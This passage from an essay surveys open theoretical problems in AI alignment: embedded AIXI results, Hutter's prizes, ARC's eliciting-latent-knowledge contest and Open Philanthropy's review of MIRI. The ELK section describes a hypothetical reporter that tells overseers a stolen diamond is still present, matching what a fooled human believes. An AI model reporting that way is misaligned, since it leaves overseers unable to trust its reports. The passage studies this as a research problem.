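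| AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying tends to zero while it survives | 2014, informally | 2016 | Martin, Australian National University; Everitt, doctoral student; Hutter, AIXI researcher |
| A class of policies that contains the best replies of its own members | 1993 for games, 2009 for AIXI | 2016 | Leike, doctoral student; Taylor and Fallenstein, MIRI staff |
| Theorems about when a world runs a program | 2015, informally | 2021 | Kosoy, MIRI research associate; Appel, her co-author |
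| Joint AIXI's predictor does not dominate AIXI's | 2009, as a proposal for a new agent | 2025 | Wyeth, doctoral student; Hutter, AIXI researcher |
| A universal predictor exists whose hypotheses can use the predictor | 2009, as part of the grain-of-truth problem | 2025 | Meulemans and colleagues, researchers in multi-agent learning |
| When one model's hidden variable determines another's | 2011, informally | 2025 | Wentworth and Lorell, independent researchers |

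Doctoral students are authors of five of these eight results, so people early in their careers have found something to prove. But Hutter co-authored four of the five, and Leike, who worked on the fifth, was his student. Most of the authors already knew algorithmic information theory or were learning it from Hutter, who invented AIXI. The sample is also small and leaves out everyone who tried one of these problems and gave up.

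Meulemans and colleagues are newcomers of another kind, a team of experienced researchers from outside the alignment community. They wanted a formal theory of agents that model themselves and each other, found this harder than expected, and worked their way back to AIXI and reflective oracles. They had done most of their work before they learned that Wyeth and his co-authors had reached some similar results. One member of the team named *Embedded Agency*, Kalai and Lehrer's work on games, and Leike's work on oracles among their inspirations. The first of these, an informal essay about the obstacles to embedded agency, helped bring the team in, although it contained no problem as precise as Hutter's.

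### Hutter's lists and small prizes

Hutter has advertised open problems for more than twenty years. In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (2003), he offered 128 euros to settle whether a textbook claim about Solomonoff's predictions was true. The predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, which allows exceptions. The textbooks claimed that they converge on every sequence that is random in Per Martin-Löf's sense, meaning that it passes every computable test of randomness. Within about a year, Hutter and the mathematician Andrej Muchnik had shown that convergence can fail on such a sequence.

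Their answer led to the question of whether some other universal mixture does converge on all of these sequences, and the textbook's web page offers 100 euros for constructing one. The prizes still listed there total between 450 and 850 euros. The largest, up to 500 euros, is for bounds on how well AIXI performs within a limited number of turns, which Hutter calls one of the core open questions about it. He adds that these problems may give determined students a way into research.

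The 2009 list contains 28 problems, which Hutter ranked by importance, difficulty and the time they would take, so that readers could see where to start and where not to. He put the problem of selected bits 16th in importance and 11th in difficulty, and expected only four others to take less time. The grain-of-truth problem came first in importance and third in difficulty. He thought a satisfactory solution to it should be worth a Nobel prize or a Turing award. Seven years later, a doctoral student and two MIRI employees published such a solution.

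Hutter gave the lowest importance ranking to the problem of showing that AIXI hardly depends on its parameters, such as its planning horizon and its universal machine. He expected this to be true, but in 2015 he and Leike proved close to the opposite for the universal machine. He had also listed the search for a "natural" universal machine, which he ranked second in importance and first in difficulty. His rankings were a poor guide to which questions would cause problems for the theory, but he stated the questions precisely enough for those problems to be found.

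### A contest without theorems

MIRI once wanted to offer much larger prizes. In 2016 it told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, once it had enough money for its own research.

Six years later, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest on a version of ontology identification that it called eliciting latent knowledge. ARC introduced the problem with a story about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and is very good at predicting what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks normal, but the AI's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone.

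ARC wanted to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault from the AI's internal state. Trainers can check its answers only in situations they understand, and two different reporters would give the same answers in all of them. One translates what the AI knows into human terms, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. When the thief fools the camera, the translator says the diamond is gone and the other reporter says it is still there. The task was to find a training method that reliably produces the translator.

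Entrants did not have to prove anything. ARC described the work as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a scenario in which that method produces the wrong reporter. The builder might propose penalizing complicated reporters, hoping that translating is simpler than simulating a person. The breaker would answer that the AI may represent the world in terms so unlike ours that translating is more complicated than simulating. The builder would then have to change the proposal or start again.

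In January and February 2022 ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for good proposals. It received 197 and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 got honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, which brought the total to $274,000. No entry solved the problem. ARC grouped the main ideas and gave counterexamples to them. Its own research later moved towards detecting when an AI's prediction has an unusual internal cause.

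The contest drew far more people in six weeks than have ever published a theorem about embedded versions of AIXI. Its rules required little mathematics and let beginners find out quickly that an idea was wrong, but not that it was right, because a proposal that survives every known counterexample may still fail against a new one. ARC's staff had to look for a counterexample to each entry, whereas Hutter only had to check a proof. Before entrants could prove that a proposal works, someone would have to define the possible AIs and what counts as a correct translation, which remains the hardest part of ontology identification.

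### What outside reviewers made of MIRI's results

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to judge, so in 2016 it organized a review of five recent results. Four technical advisers examined the work. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews, but did not see one result, which MIRI had not yet written up. The selection favoured newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what further hires would contribute. The review therefore gives some evidence of what newcomers to MIRI's problems had produced, but none of the five results was about AIXI or ontological crises. Four concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, and one concerned systems that reason about computations like their own.

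Both groups generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. A clear exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they expected a supervised student to get much more done in that time. The students in the table, most of whom worked with Hutter, fit that expectation.

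The advisers considered relevance separately and generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI, although some thought it could help. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It then raised its support to $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative and that most of the criticisms were reasonable. But it disagreed with reviewers that two papers on logical uncertainty were unimportant. Those papers had led directly to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. MIRI allowed that its explanations might be weak, or that the importance of the results might be hard to judge from the papers alone.

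Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without long conversations, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence about its progress. This is also a problem for newcomers, who can't expect long conversations with the people who judge their work.

MIRI had also submitted the grain-of-truth paper, but Open Philanthropy did not review it because it failed to meet other criteria. This was unfortunate, because it was the MIRI result from those years that reviewers could most easily have compared with a problem that someone outside the institute had already stated and called important.

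### When an AI can find the proof

AI systems now prove research-level theorems, and they have already been useful on at least one of these problems. Language models helped Lorell prove the result about stochastic natural latents after the first attempt failed, and Lean verified the proof.

Several other questions are nearly ready for a newcomer to give to an AI. One is Wyeth and Hutter's conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's predictor, which is a statement about two defined functions. Another comes from Lattimore and colleagues, whose theorem covers rules that either predict the next bit or explicitly decline to. They suspected that it fails for rules that may decline by running forever, because no program can then reliably find a rule's first mistake. Both questions still need some work on writing out the definitions.

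Nobody could do that with the question of whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments, because "reasonable" has no definition. An AI could suggest one, but a person would still have to decide whether it captures the complaint. The same is true of Soares's request for a set of environments, a score and a distribution.

This makes a well-stated problem less useful to a newcomer who wants to make a name, because an AI may find the proof first, but more useful to one who wants the answer or works without a supervisor. A beginner can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct, without the private contacts that Lattimore had or the long conversations that MIRI thought its reviewers needed. But Lean checks only what the beginner has written down. For example, the verified proof about natural latents does not show that diamonds have a natural latent.

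The proof left open exactly how much the errors have to grow. Commenters have narrowed this down but have not found the best possible factor. Finding it is a problem that a beginner can understand in an afternoon.
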